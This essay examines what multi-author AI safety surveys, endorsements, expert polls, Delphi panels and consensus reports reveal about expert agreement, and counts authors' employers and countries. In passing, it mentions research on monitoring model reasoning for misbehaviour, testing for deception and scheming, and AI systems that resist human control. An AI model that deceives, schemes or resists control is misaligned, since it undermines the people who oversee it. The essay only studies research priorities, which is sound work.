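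Dang and Bright's historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of pairs of particles, when the leading theory was that they were pulses in the ether. His main critic, Charles Barkla, had experimental results that Bragg's theory couldn't explain, and in 1912 an experiment with crystals showed that Bragg was wrong. Yet his papers prompted a lot of useful research, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work that grew out of it. Dang and Bright argue that Bragg didn't believe his theory, citing a 1910 letter in which he called it the best model available and said he didn't want to be dogmatic. That sounds more like caution than disbelief. So the case is convincing evidence that false and poorly supported conclusions can be useful, but weaker evidence about conclusions that authors don't believe.

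Dang and Bright give two main reasons for their view. First, science makes progress partly because people pursue rival theories at the same time, and at most one of the rivals can be right. For example, Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays and Barkla with lower-energy ones, and the conflict between their published results eventually helped physicists see that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced. If both had kept quiet until they were sure, this might have taken much longer. Second, many published findings on hard questions turn out to be wrong, and a scientist who knows this should doubt their own findings too. If scientists could publish only what they believed, the rule would favour people who were ignorant of this record or arrogant enough to think it didn't apply to them.

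They propose replacing belief with a standard that depends on the field. A conclusion is acceptable if the study's own evidence, together with the literature that the field expects its authors to have read, would justify believing it.

This argument only partly covers open-problem surveys. Dang and Bright exclude statements to policymakers, such as the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and hold them to a different standard. Some surveys address both researchers and policymakers. The governance survey, for example, comes with a policy brief, and a co-author who doubted a claim would need a better reason for leaving it in the brief than in the main text.

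The argument also defends bold hypotheses, but surveys contain few of them. When survey authors write that nobody has a reliable way to do something, they are reporting the state of the research, and the report isn't useful if they think it is wrong. Dang and Bright's view fits better where a survey recommends a research direction, because an author can be right to urge students to try an approach even while giving it a one-in-ten chance of working.

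Many scientists would say that signing a paper means asserting what is in it. *Rules for collaborative scientific writing* (2016), a guide to writing papers in groups, asks whether each prospective co-author understands the complete work well enough to explain and defend it to colleagues. It calls co-authorship a "serious commitment" because the author's reputation now depends on the paper being right. The medical editors' rule that members of a group should have "full confidence" in one another's work supports the same view. Bright and colleagues read that rule as a demand for unanimity, though they suspect the editors mainly wanted to be able to assign blame in cases of fraud.

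This view matches how people usually read a name on a statement. A minister's adviser who sees Yoshua Bengio's name on a survey will assume that Bengio accepts what it says, and will feel misled to learn that he only advised on two pages. Bright and colleagues admit that their position may conflict with an intuitive rule of honesty, and they leave the question open. But the surveys would lose most of their section authors under the stricter view, as they would under a strict reading of the medical editors' rule, and with them the knowledge they were recruited for.

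*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article on the use of AI tools in scholarship, takes a position in between. It holds that contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution, which it calls having authorial warrant for them, but don't have to answer for the whole paper. It cites Levy (2025), who argues that large collaborations often have no one answerable for the whole paper, even when everyone involved is human. On this account, Korinek vouches for little in the language model survey beyond the part he wrote, which was probably about economic effects.

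In a large survey, each author most likely vouches only for the parts they worked on, so any one claim has only a few people behind it.

A disclaimer removes much of the conflict between these positions. Even someone who thinks a signature is an assertion can accept that the author may cancel it in advance. Nobody who has read the governance survey's note could fairly say that any of the 31 other authors was pretending to believe everything in the paper. But people who see only a citation don't get that warning, because reference lists omit both the note and the marks for advisors.

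Some projects have long author lists that clearly don't represent a shared opinion. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test for AI models made up of questions from many people, offered co-authorship to everyone who had a question accepted and ranked authors by their number of accepted questions. Many contributors chose to stay anonymous. The list records who supplied what, and it implies at most that people thought their own questions were good. Surveys use the same kind of list for a text made of arguments, so readers can much more easily mistake it for a sign of agreement.

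### What does it mean that nobody refused to sign?

The best reason to treat a broad author list as evidence is that people can refuse to be on it. In 2008, physicists on the CDF experiment at Fermilab, a US particle accelerator laboratory, reported signs of extra muons, a type of subatomic particle. Some people interpreted the result as a hint of new physics. According to Bright and colleagues, nearly a third of the roughly 600 scientists involved refused to sign the paper. If all 600 had signed, outsiders would have had good reason to think the group as a whole found the analysis acceptable.

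The same reasoning applies to surveys, if more weakly. Researchers care about their reputations, and *Rules for collaborative scientific writing* reports that people who feel they don't meet the threshold for co-authorship generally take themselves off the list. So the 42 people listed on the language model survey presumably found nothing in it bad enough to make them leave. That is a real kind of agreement, and it counts most when the authors come from groups with different interests. The auditing paper's authors include people at an insurance start-up, a browser company and several universities, and none of them objected strongly enough to proposals for outside audits to drop out.

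This evidence is weaker for surveys than for CDF because a survey's author list doesn't show who declined. CDF had a known membership, so readers could see which names were missing.

A doctoral student who has spent two months on one section is unlikely to refuse authorship, and give up the credit, because of a paragraph in another section. Even a senior author may sign a paper without fully agreeing with it. Richard Lewontin wrote "The Spandrels of San Marco", a famous 1979 paper on evolutionary biology, with Stephen Jay Gould. In an interview published in 2015, Lewontin said that Gould had written most of it and that he himself didn't completely agree with its more polemical sections. He was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. But the paper had only two authors, and each had far more influence over the text than anyone has in a group of 40. Bright and colleagues think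 that when a paper has only two authors, both should agree with everything in it, and that if Lewontin's account is right, Gould should have published alone.

A disclaimer makes a survey easier to sign but makes each signature weaker evidence of agreement. The governance survey's note let people join even if they couldn't endorse the whole paper. The note is honest, and it probably helped the leads recruit a wider range of people. Without it, some of the 31 might have stayed away, and the remaining names would have been better evidence that experts agree. For a list of research problems, though, the wider range of knowledge is probably worth more than that evidence.

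### Agreement about what?

Even if every author of a survey agreed with every sentence, readers could still mistake what the authors agreed on. For example, the governance survey includes the problem of verifying where a chip is. A person can accept that this problem is open without thinking that it matters, and can think that it matters without putting it ahead of other problems.

| Claim | The claim applied to chip location | How much a signature shows |
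|---|---|---|
| The problem is open | Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to verify where a chip is | A fair amount, if the signer knows the subject |
| The problem matters | A good way to verify it would help people to govern AI | Something, depending on what the survey says about importance |
| The problem matters most | Researchers should work on this before the other problems | Almost nothing |

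Whether a problem is open is the easiest of these to judge. A specialist can check the literature to see whether anyone has solved it, and two or three specialists who agree are usually enough. Thirty more co-authors from other fields add little support, but readers hardly need them.

Whether a problem matters depends on values and on predictions about how AI will develop, so broader agreement would be more informative here. The surveys differ in how much they claim. Anwar and colleagues call their 18 challenges foundational, meaning that it would be very difficult to assure the safety of language models without overcoming them. A co-author who thought one of the 18 was trivial would have reason to object, so the finished list is some evidence that the authors think all of them are important. Reuel and colleagues make the weaker claim that progress on their problems would help on balance,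 and they don't expect anyone to use all the solutions within one system of governance. A co-author of that survey could easily think a third of the problems were not worth much effort.

Neither survey ranks its problems, though Anwar and colleagues had criteria for choosing their 18 challenges. Two people could both have signed even if one would spend the entire research budget on interpretability and the other would spend none of it there. A funder with money for three projects would have to ask each of the 42 authors which ones to choose, and their answers might all differ.

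## What do processes designed to find consensus do differently?

Several groups have tried to find out directly what experts agree on, or to write a text that a large and varied group would accept, so a funder doesn't have to guess from a list of authors. The groups differ mainly in whether they asked each expert for their own view and whether readers can see who disagreed.

### How much agreement is behind the Singapore Consensus?

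*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of two meetings in Singapore. The first, on 26 April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The document draws on the International AI Safety Report and a dozen earlier lists of research priorities, including lists by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the open-problem surveys by Anwar and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times.

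The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. A team of seven coordinated the writing, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. They updated the 2025 text using the International AI Safety Report and other recent research. The draft went to all participants and to a steering committee of 14 that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. After several more rounds of comments and revisions, the writers published the new edition and listed the participants as contributors.

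In describing the two processes, the writers mention comments and revisions but no vote, no rating of the priorities and no record of objections. If consensus means that every participant accepts the same claims, these documents don't establish it, because nobody reports asking each participant whether they accept them. The writers claim only that they designed the text to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", which leaves room for a few people who disagreed. The official announcement of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a stronger claim, that over 100 participants "demonstrate consensus" on research priorities.

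Suppose that ten of the 100 participants thought research on watermarking AI-generated text was a waste of money. They could have said so in their comments, and the writers could have cut the topic, softened the wording or left it alone. Unless the writers cut the topic, readers could not tell that anyone had objected. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a participant who sent no comment on a section may have agreed with it, not known the subject or not read it.

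The order of work matters too, because people who comment on a draft mostly correct what is in it and are less likely to notice what is missing. The writers therefore settled much of the content when they chose which earlier lists to draw on.

The organisers also chose subjects on which people were likely to agree. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they aimed to identify research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". As with the problems in a survey, it is easier to agree on a list of such areas than on their order of priority. The 2026 writers excluded AI policy research and highlighted "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies and countries lose little by working together. They compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This is a sensible way to get competitors to cooperate, but it leaves out many of the questions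 on which they would have disagreed.

The 2026 edition also has a summary for policymakers, which lists the research directions that "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and models whose parameters anyone can download. "Most urgent" is a stronger claim than "valuable" and needs stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell whether 30 or 90 of the participants judged a direction to be among the most urgent, or which directions they thought could wait.

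The documents are still better evidence of agreement than an ordinary author list in one respect, because people from American and Chinese institutions, and from competing companies, could object to the same text before it came out. Their opinions are probably less correlated than those of forty colleagues, so their acceptance counts for more. It most likely means that few participants strongly opposed anything in the text.

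### Who decides what goes into the International AI Safety Report?

The 2026 Singapore writers describe their document as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments started the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out in detail who did what:

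| Group | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Yoshua Bengio) | 1 | Oversees the report and has ultimate responsibility for it |
| Writing team | over 30 | Writes the report and decides its content jointly, led by the chair |
| Expert Advisory Panel | nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations | Gives technical feedback |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Review the combined draft |
| Companies and civil society groups | 18 companies and about 30 other organisations | Review the combined draft |

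Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. The panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups then reviewed a combined draft. The writers and the chair considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate".

The panel advises the chair and can't block a sentence, so the writing team, under Bengio, decides any disputed passage. A government that dislikes a finding can only argue against it through its nominee. This protects the writers from political pressure, but it also means that the names of 30 countries on the report aren't evidence that those countries accept its contents.

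Bengio, who as chair is responsible for the report, doesn't necessarily accept all of it either. According to the disclaimer, the report need not represent the views of the chair, anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or the governments that supported it. By contrast, the two people responsible for the governance survey also endorse its text. It is reasonable for a chair not to endorse everything in the report when his job is to summarise other people's research.

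The writers show disagreement mostly as uncertainty about the world. In the executive summary, for example, they say that AI progress between now and 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, and they give examples of what might cause a slowdown or an acceleration. A policymaker learns that all three are plausible, but not how many of the 30 writers expect each one, or whether the senior advisers were evenly divided. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also used scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts help because they replace a word like "plausible" with a number that readers can compare with others.

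The writers describe their aim as a "shared understanding" and make no specific policy recommendations. This goal is easier to reach than a consensus on what to do, because people can share an understanding of the evidence and still want different laws.

The report and the Singapore Consensus also have several people in common. Bengio chairs the report and sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Casper belonged to the report's writing group, and Mindermann was a scientific adviser to its chair. The Singapore writers also used the report as a source, so agreement between the two documents is rather weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

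### Can authors label the problems on which experts disagree?

The writers of both documents look for common ground. Ziosi and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their survey of frontier AI risk management, and marked the places where they found none. They give each problem one of three labels:

- *Lack of consensus* means that scientists or engineers haven't agreed on an answer.
- *Misalignment* means that AI developers' practices don't fit established risk management, or that AI makes the established methods hard to apply.
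- *Shortcomings in implementation* means that people apparently agree on what to do, but organisations don't do it or do it badly.

The labels are useful because the problems need different remedies. More research may settle a disagreement among scientists. Standards bodies are better suited to handle a mismatch with established practice, and poor implementation may need regulation or better incentives.

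At least eight of the survey's 39 problems are labeled "lack of consensus", compared with at least 18 for misalignment, the most common label. One of the eight is how much access outside assessors should have to a company's models, since assessors with too little access may miss dangers and those with too much might leak the company's secrets. Another is how to keep tests of a model's abilities valid as models improve. Five of the eight come from risk analysis, the stage where people measure how likely and how severe a harm is.

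A reader learns more from labels like these than from a long author list, because each label applies to a single problem. Unlike the list, the labels can show that the survey's authors think experts are divided on outside access but broadly agree on the need to report serious incidents.

But the authors assigned the labels themselves after reviewing the literature, and they describe no poll. When they label a problem "shortcomings in implementation", they also claim, without a count, that people broadly agree on what to do. A specialist who rejected the accepted answer might object more to that label than to "lack of consensus".

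The label also covers both disagreement and ignorance. One of the eight problems is how to make "unlearning" last, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a toxin. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods usually suppress the ability, but determined users can bring it back. Researchers may well agree on that but lack a method that works. A problem that split researchers into two camps with rival theories would get the same label, although a funder might want to treat the two situations differently.

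This example also shows why the Singapore documents and the survey don't conflict. The 2026 Singapore writers include reliable unlearning among the priorities for models that anyone can download. Experts can agree that a problem deserves research because nobody has a solution that everyone accepts.

### What does a separate list of endorsers show?

A paper can also list the people who endorse it separately from the people who wrote it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lists about forty authors and, separately, four expert endorsers: Samuel Bowman, Geoffrey Hinton, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. The paper discusses whether developers can watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

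An endorser's name is easier to interpret than a co-author's because endorsers get no authorship credit and sign only to show support. The endorsements are therefore fairly good evidence that four well-known researchers agree with the paper's main message.

Endorsements are weak evidence about the views of anyone who isn't listed, since readers can't see who declined, just as with an author list. An endorsement also covers the whole text, so readers can't see an endorser's reservations. That matters little for a short paper with one main message, but few people could honestly endorse everything in a survey with 18 challenges and 200 questions, so the list of endorsers might be very short.

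Readers also can't tell from endorsers what the authors think. Lead authors could fix this by asking each co-author whether they endorse the full text and marking the names of those who do. In the governance survey, the mark would have appeared beside at least the two leads and perhaps another twenty people, who were not asked whether they endorsed the full text.

### What happens when researchers poll the experts?

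The most direct approach is to ask each expert a question and count the answers. Joe O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey*, and 53 of the 515 people they invited responded. That is 10.3 per cent, although the paper gives 10.6. They sent reminders and, in February 2025, invited 45 more experts in categories with few replies, but still got fewer replies than they wanted.

Respondents answered anonymously. They chose from 20 categories the ones that matched their expertise, and then rated the research areas inside them. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

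- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Here are the six highest scores and three from further down the ranking, with the number of people who rated each area in brackets.

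| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
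| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| Studying how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Six of the ten areas they rated most promising aim to improve tests for dangerous abilities, and classic machine learning theory ranked at the bottom. Some security work, such as controlling access to models, scored high on importance but low on tractability, so it may need far more than $10 million.

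These are priorities, which none of the open-problem surveys provide. But so few people gave ratings that one person could change the order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three strongly agreed that it was important. If one of them had merely agreed, the area would have dropped to third place, and if one had been neutral, to sixth. The authors ask readers to treat the results as directional.

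The poll is more convincing as a record of disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues calculated the variance of the ratings for each area, which measures how far apart they are. Detecting hidden abilities had 16 raters and one of the lowest variances, so many experts gave it similar scores. Ratings varied most for designing AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, and for analysing features and circuits, which means tracing the parts of a neural network that carry out a computation.

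For features and circuits, we can work out roughly how the seven people voted on importance. Their average was 3.43 and their variance 2.95, and only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit both figures:

- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1
- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1

The average is closest to "neutral", the one answer none of the seven gave. Most thought the work was important, and the rest thought it wasn't. All seven had chosen to rate interpretability because they knew about it. An author list like the one on the 29-author interpretability review could include people from both sides without showing that they disagree.

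The poll's ranking omits any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems that aren't language models. A reader who looked only at the ranking might think that experts considered privacy unimportant, when hardly anyone had rated it.

Respondents also rated fields they had chosen themselves, and people tend to think well of their own field. Because the answers were anonymous, the authors couldn't check for this bias. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which the authors treat as a strong signal. But the result isn't very surprising, since most researchers probably believe their own subject is important and could use $10 million.

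The list of questions also came partly from the surveys. O'Brien and colleagues took their initial categories mainly from Anwar and colleagues, then revised them with about 15 experts. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. A poll can correct a survey's priorities but is less good at finding what the survey left out.

### Does the Delphi method solve these problems?

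The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other, which a single poll doesn't, while limiting the influence that the most famous person in the room would have in a meeting. Organisers question a panel several times, keep the answers anonymous, and show panellists one another's answers and reasons between rounds, so that anyone can change their mind privately.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, such as false information and the concentration of power, by how severe the harm might be over the next five years. The worst rating, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

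The panel gave 18 of the 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10 per cent, but all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to deceive people or help to develop weapons, tied with competition between developers for the highest average severity. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent without new safeguards.

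These figures are the panel's average beliefs, not measured frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The averages alone also don't show how much the experts agreed. An average of 21.5 per cent could come from a panel where nearly everyone said about 20, or from one where most people said 5 and a minority said 70. The authors give a range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but that shows how precisely they know the average, not how far apart the individual answers were. They have published their data, so other researchers can look at the spread.

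The written reasons are an advantage over a simple poll. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, in case such systems can be harmed. The severity scale had no category for this, so the experts had to adapt the one for human rights. Several explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, not a judgment that the risk was unimportant, so the authors left it out of their main chart. Without these comments, a low score would have suggested that the experts considered the risk a low priority.

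The paper also shows that an author list may not indicate agreement. It has 188 authors, including Casper, Bucknall and Ziosi. Five formed the core research team. The others are credited only with "investigation", and many of them took part as panellists. Because the panel's answers were anonymous, we can't tell what any author thinks about any of the 24 risks. An author could have put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent every time and still be listed on a paper that reports an average of 21.5 per cent.

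The Delphi method also has some well-known weaknesses:

- *People may conform anyway.* Someone who sees that their answer is far from the average may move towards it because being an outlier is uncomfortable, even if nobody has given them a good reason.
- *People may drop out.* Suppose 100 experts start, and 70 of them think a problem is urgent. If half of the other 30 give up after the first round and everyone else stays, the share who think it urgent rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.
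- *The organisers have a lot of influence.* They choose the panel, write the questions and often decide what share of the panel counts as a consensus. A study that sets the bar at 80 per cent would report a consensus in the second round of this example but not in the first.

Conformity is probably the least of these worries for open-problem surveys, because an anonymous panel faces less pressure to conform than co-authors who comment on a shared draft under their own names. Dropout is harder to avoid. Three rounds of questions about 200 research problems would take each expert many hours, and those who care most about the subject are the most likely to finish.

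### What could survey authors learn from the climate panel?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since the late 1980s, so its methods have had much longer to develop. Governments and approved organisations nominate experts, and the scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups choose authors from the nominees. They look for expertise, but also for a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of new and returning authors. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC received 2,858 nominations and selected 721 people, about one in four.

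These numbers show readers how large the pool was, which no open-problem survey does. Readers still can't see who declined to be nominated, but they know that someone other than the lead authors put the names forward, which makes it harder to fill a report with the leads' friends.

The IPCC also assesses agreement claim by claim. Its authors rate how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far that evidence agrees, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Like the labels that Ziosi and colleagues use, these ratings come from the author team and not from a poll, but they are more informative because a reader can distinguish a finding with little evidence from one with plenty of conflicting evidence. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can see what critics objected to and how the authors answered them.

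The best-known criticism is that the process favours cautious wording. A group can most easily agree on claims that its most sceptical members accept, so potentially alarming but uncertain findings tend to get weaker or disappear. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the full effect of ice sheets flowing faster into the sea, because the authors thought that published research didn't yet allow an estimate. They said so openly, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. That year, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention away from a serious possibility.

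The same could happen in AI safety, where some of the worst outcomes researchers worry about have no precedent and little direct evidence. A writing team that kept only what everyone accepted might list faulty tests and weak safeguards but say little about systems that resist human control. The team could reduce this risk by publishing the range of expert opinion beside the agreed text, or by letting a minority write a short dissent, as judges on many appeal courts do.

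Governments are a second source of pressure. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to reject the findings later but also lets them bargain over the wording. Government nominees only advise on the International AI Safety Report, so its writers avoid that bargaining and can be blunter, though governments can also ignore the report more easily.

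None of these processes does everything well. The polls record individual views but depend on who answers, while the negotiated documents bring in more institutions but hide most of the disagreement:

| Process | Who chooses the participants | Are views recorded individually? | Is dissent visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | The conference organisers | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel, but not the writers | No | Partly, as a range of possible outcomes without names |
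| Ziosi and colleagues | Probably the lead authors | No | Yes for each problem, but not who disagrees |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Probably the lead authors | Only for the four endorsers | No |
| *Expert Survey* | The organisers, mainly from the authors of key publications | Yes, anonymously | Yes, as the variance of the ratings |
| Saeri and colleagues | The research team | Yes, anonymously | Partly, through the written reasons and published data |
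| IPCC | Governments and approved organisations nominate, and the working groups' leaders select | No | Partly, through confidence levels and published review comments |

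## How many of the authors work in industry, universities and nonprofits?

Most survey authors work at universities. On five surveys from 2023 to 2026, university staff and students hold 113 of the 165 author places, people at nonprofits or working independently hold 40, and people at companies of any kind hold ten. Each person is counted once per survey, so Stephen Casper, who is on all five, counts five times. Where authors work matters because a group's opinions are better evidence when its members have different employers and interests.

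### How does the count work?

The count puts each person in one of five classes:

- *Frontier lab* means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.
- *Other company* means any other business, including large ones such as Microsoft.
- *University* includes institutes inside or closely tied to universities, such as Mila in Montreal.
- *Nonprofit or independent* covers charities, think tanks and people who give no employer.
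- *Government* covers ministries, regulators, public research institutes and international bodies.

People with two affiliations are counted under the one listed first beside their name. This rule is common, but it favours the leads' own institutions when affiliations are numbered in order of first appearance and each person's numbers run from low to high, as in the governance survey by Reuel and colleagues. Peter Wills has the numbers 2 and 10, for the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford comes first because one of the two leads, Ben Bucknall, was there.

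Five authors on that survey have affiliations in two classes. Depending on which affiliation counts, the university total could fall from 19 to as low as 15, and the nonprofit total could rise from ten to as high as 13. The choice has little effect on the industry total. Two university authors also list a company. Sanmi Koyejo lists Virtue AI on the governance survey, and Tim Rudner lists Vijil on the survey of frontier AI risk management. Counting them as industry would raise that total from ten places to 12.

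| Document | People | Frontier lab | Other company | University | Nonprofit or independent | Government | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF survey, 2023 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model safety survey, 2024 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance survey, 2025 version | 33 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Interpretability review, 2025 | 29 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
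| Risk management survey, 2026 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | 120 | 5 | 17 | 27 | 40 | 28 | 3 |

The "unclear" column is for small organisations whose names don't reveal what they are, such as Noema Research and Modulo Research.

### Where are the industry authors?

Seven of the ten industry author listings across the surveys are on the interpretability review by Sharkey and colleagues. It lists three people from Anthropic (Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu) and two from Google DeepMind (Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda). According to a note, Wu did the work before he joined Anthropic, so four of the 29 authors were at a frontier lab when they contributed. Two more worked at start-ups, Leap Laboratories and Goodfire. Nonprofits are still the largest group, partly because six of their 13 authors were at Apollo Research.

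The other three industry authors worked on the governance survey. Sara Hooker was at Cohere for AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and Irene Solaiman and Sasha Luccioni were at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. The RLHF, language model safety and risk management surveys have no author whose first affiliation is a company, and no survey has an author from a government.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has a far more mixed list of 120 people, including the steering committee and the secretariat. Two were from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The 17 people from other companies include one each from Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. These five companies all build large models, so a looser definition of a frontier lab would include them and double the lab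 total to ten.

The government total of 28 also needs a caution. Ten of these people worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singapore regulator whose staff also ran much of the secretariat. Eight more worked at public research institutes, such as Shanghai AI Lab and Inria, France's national institute for computing research. Counting these institutes as academic would put 35 people in the university column and 20 in the government column.

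Lab employees can also agree more easily to be contributors than to write part of a survey. Euronews (2025) reported that the same four labs had sent people to the first meeting.

### Which countries and disciplines do they come from?

Most survey authors work in the United States or Britain. The RLHF survey lists 32 authors, 21 at American institutions and six at British ones. The language model safety survey lists 16 in the United States, at least 17 in Britain, and the rest in Canada, Switzerland, Germany, Spain and China.

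Across the five surveys, only four of the 165 author places belong to people whose title-page affiliation is clearly outside Europe and North America. They were at Peking University, Tel Aviv University, the University of Melbourne and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. This count is based on where the employers are located, and many authors at American and British universities come from other countries.

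Of the 120 people on the Singapore list, 22 worked for organisations headquartered in mainland China, and at least 30 worked for organisations in Singapore. The Chinese share is far higher than on any survey, probably because the organisers set out to bring Chinese and Western researchers together and Concordia AI helped run the meeting. The Singaporean share is most likely high because the meeting was held in Singapore.

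Disciplines are much harder to count, because authors usually print their university and not their department. A reader who didn't already know Anton Korinek would see only "University of Virginia" and couldn't tell that he is an economist. The RLHF survey lists seven authors at MIT's computer science laboratory, and an affiliation such as the Centre for the Governance of AI gives some hint of an author's interests, but this is too little information for a table. Authors could easily fix this by adding one word after their names, such as "law" or "economics".

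### What happens when authors change jobs?

An affiliation on a paper records where someone worked at the time, and people in this field move often. The 2024 survey lists Korinek only at the University of Virginia, but a September 2026 paper lists him at both Virginia and Anthropic. The 2023 RLHF survey lists Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, and she later went to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Reuel and colleagues include a 2024 publication led by Dragan among their examples of what industry has done about AI governance.

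Counting by current employer would change the zeros for the first two surveys to at least one each. That count wouldn't necessarily be better, because bias depends on what an author stood to gain when writing, and Dragan signed the RLHF survey as a Berkeley professor. But an author may already have been hoping for a job at a lab, or talking to one, and neither count would show that.

Other moves don't involve frontier labs. Hooker was at Adaption Labs by the time of the 2026 Singapore document. Lisa Soder co-wrote the governance survey while at a European think tank and later joined the European Union's AI Office, moving from a nonprofit to a regulator. Casper's affiliation changed from MIT on the risk management survey in February 2026 to Harvard in July.

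People also take what they learned at labs to jobs elsewhere. The interpretability review lists William Saunders under METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but he used to work at OpenAI, where he led the experiment on model-written summaries that Casper and colleagues cite. The table correctly counts him among the 13 nonprofit authors, but it doesn't show his experience at a frontier lab.

### Can lab staff shape a paper without being authors?

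The language model safety survey has no lab authors, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and Sam Bowman, then at Anthropic, gave feedback on the early plans. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, commented on the draft.

Their advice may have changed which sections exist, or it may have had no effect. Anwar and his co-authors decided what to do with it, and nobody has published the outlines, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished survey. The zero in the table is an accurate count of authors, but it doesn't mean the labs had no input.

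### Who pays the people at nonprofits and universities?

The table classifies organisations as nonprofits by their legal form, regardless of where their money comes from. The clearest case is Chris Meserole, who sat on the Singapore steering committee for the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a nonprofit, so the table counts him among the 40 people in that column, but AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it and are members. When Anwar and colleagues list organisations that recognise the difficulty of making language models safe, they put the Forum under private AI laboratories.

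Individual donors can also have financial interests in labs. Jaan Tallinn appears on the Singapore list under the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. A reader who saw only the word "nonprofit" would probably want to know about that investment, though it doesn't make his advice wrong. He has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, and an investor may want a company he partly owns to be careful.

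Several nonprofits may depend on the same source of money, which could reduce the number of independent opinions a list represents. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has made grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. All three have people on these lists. Their staff disagree about many things, and a grant doesn't determine what a researcher thinks. But a funder tends to support people who find its main concerns reasonable, so three organisations that share a funder are likely to be more alike than three picked at random.

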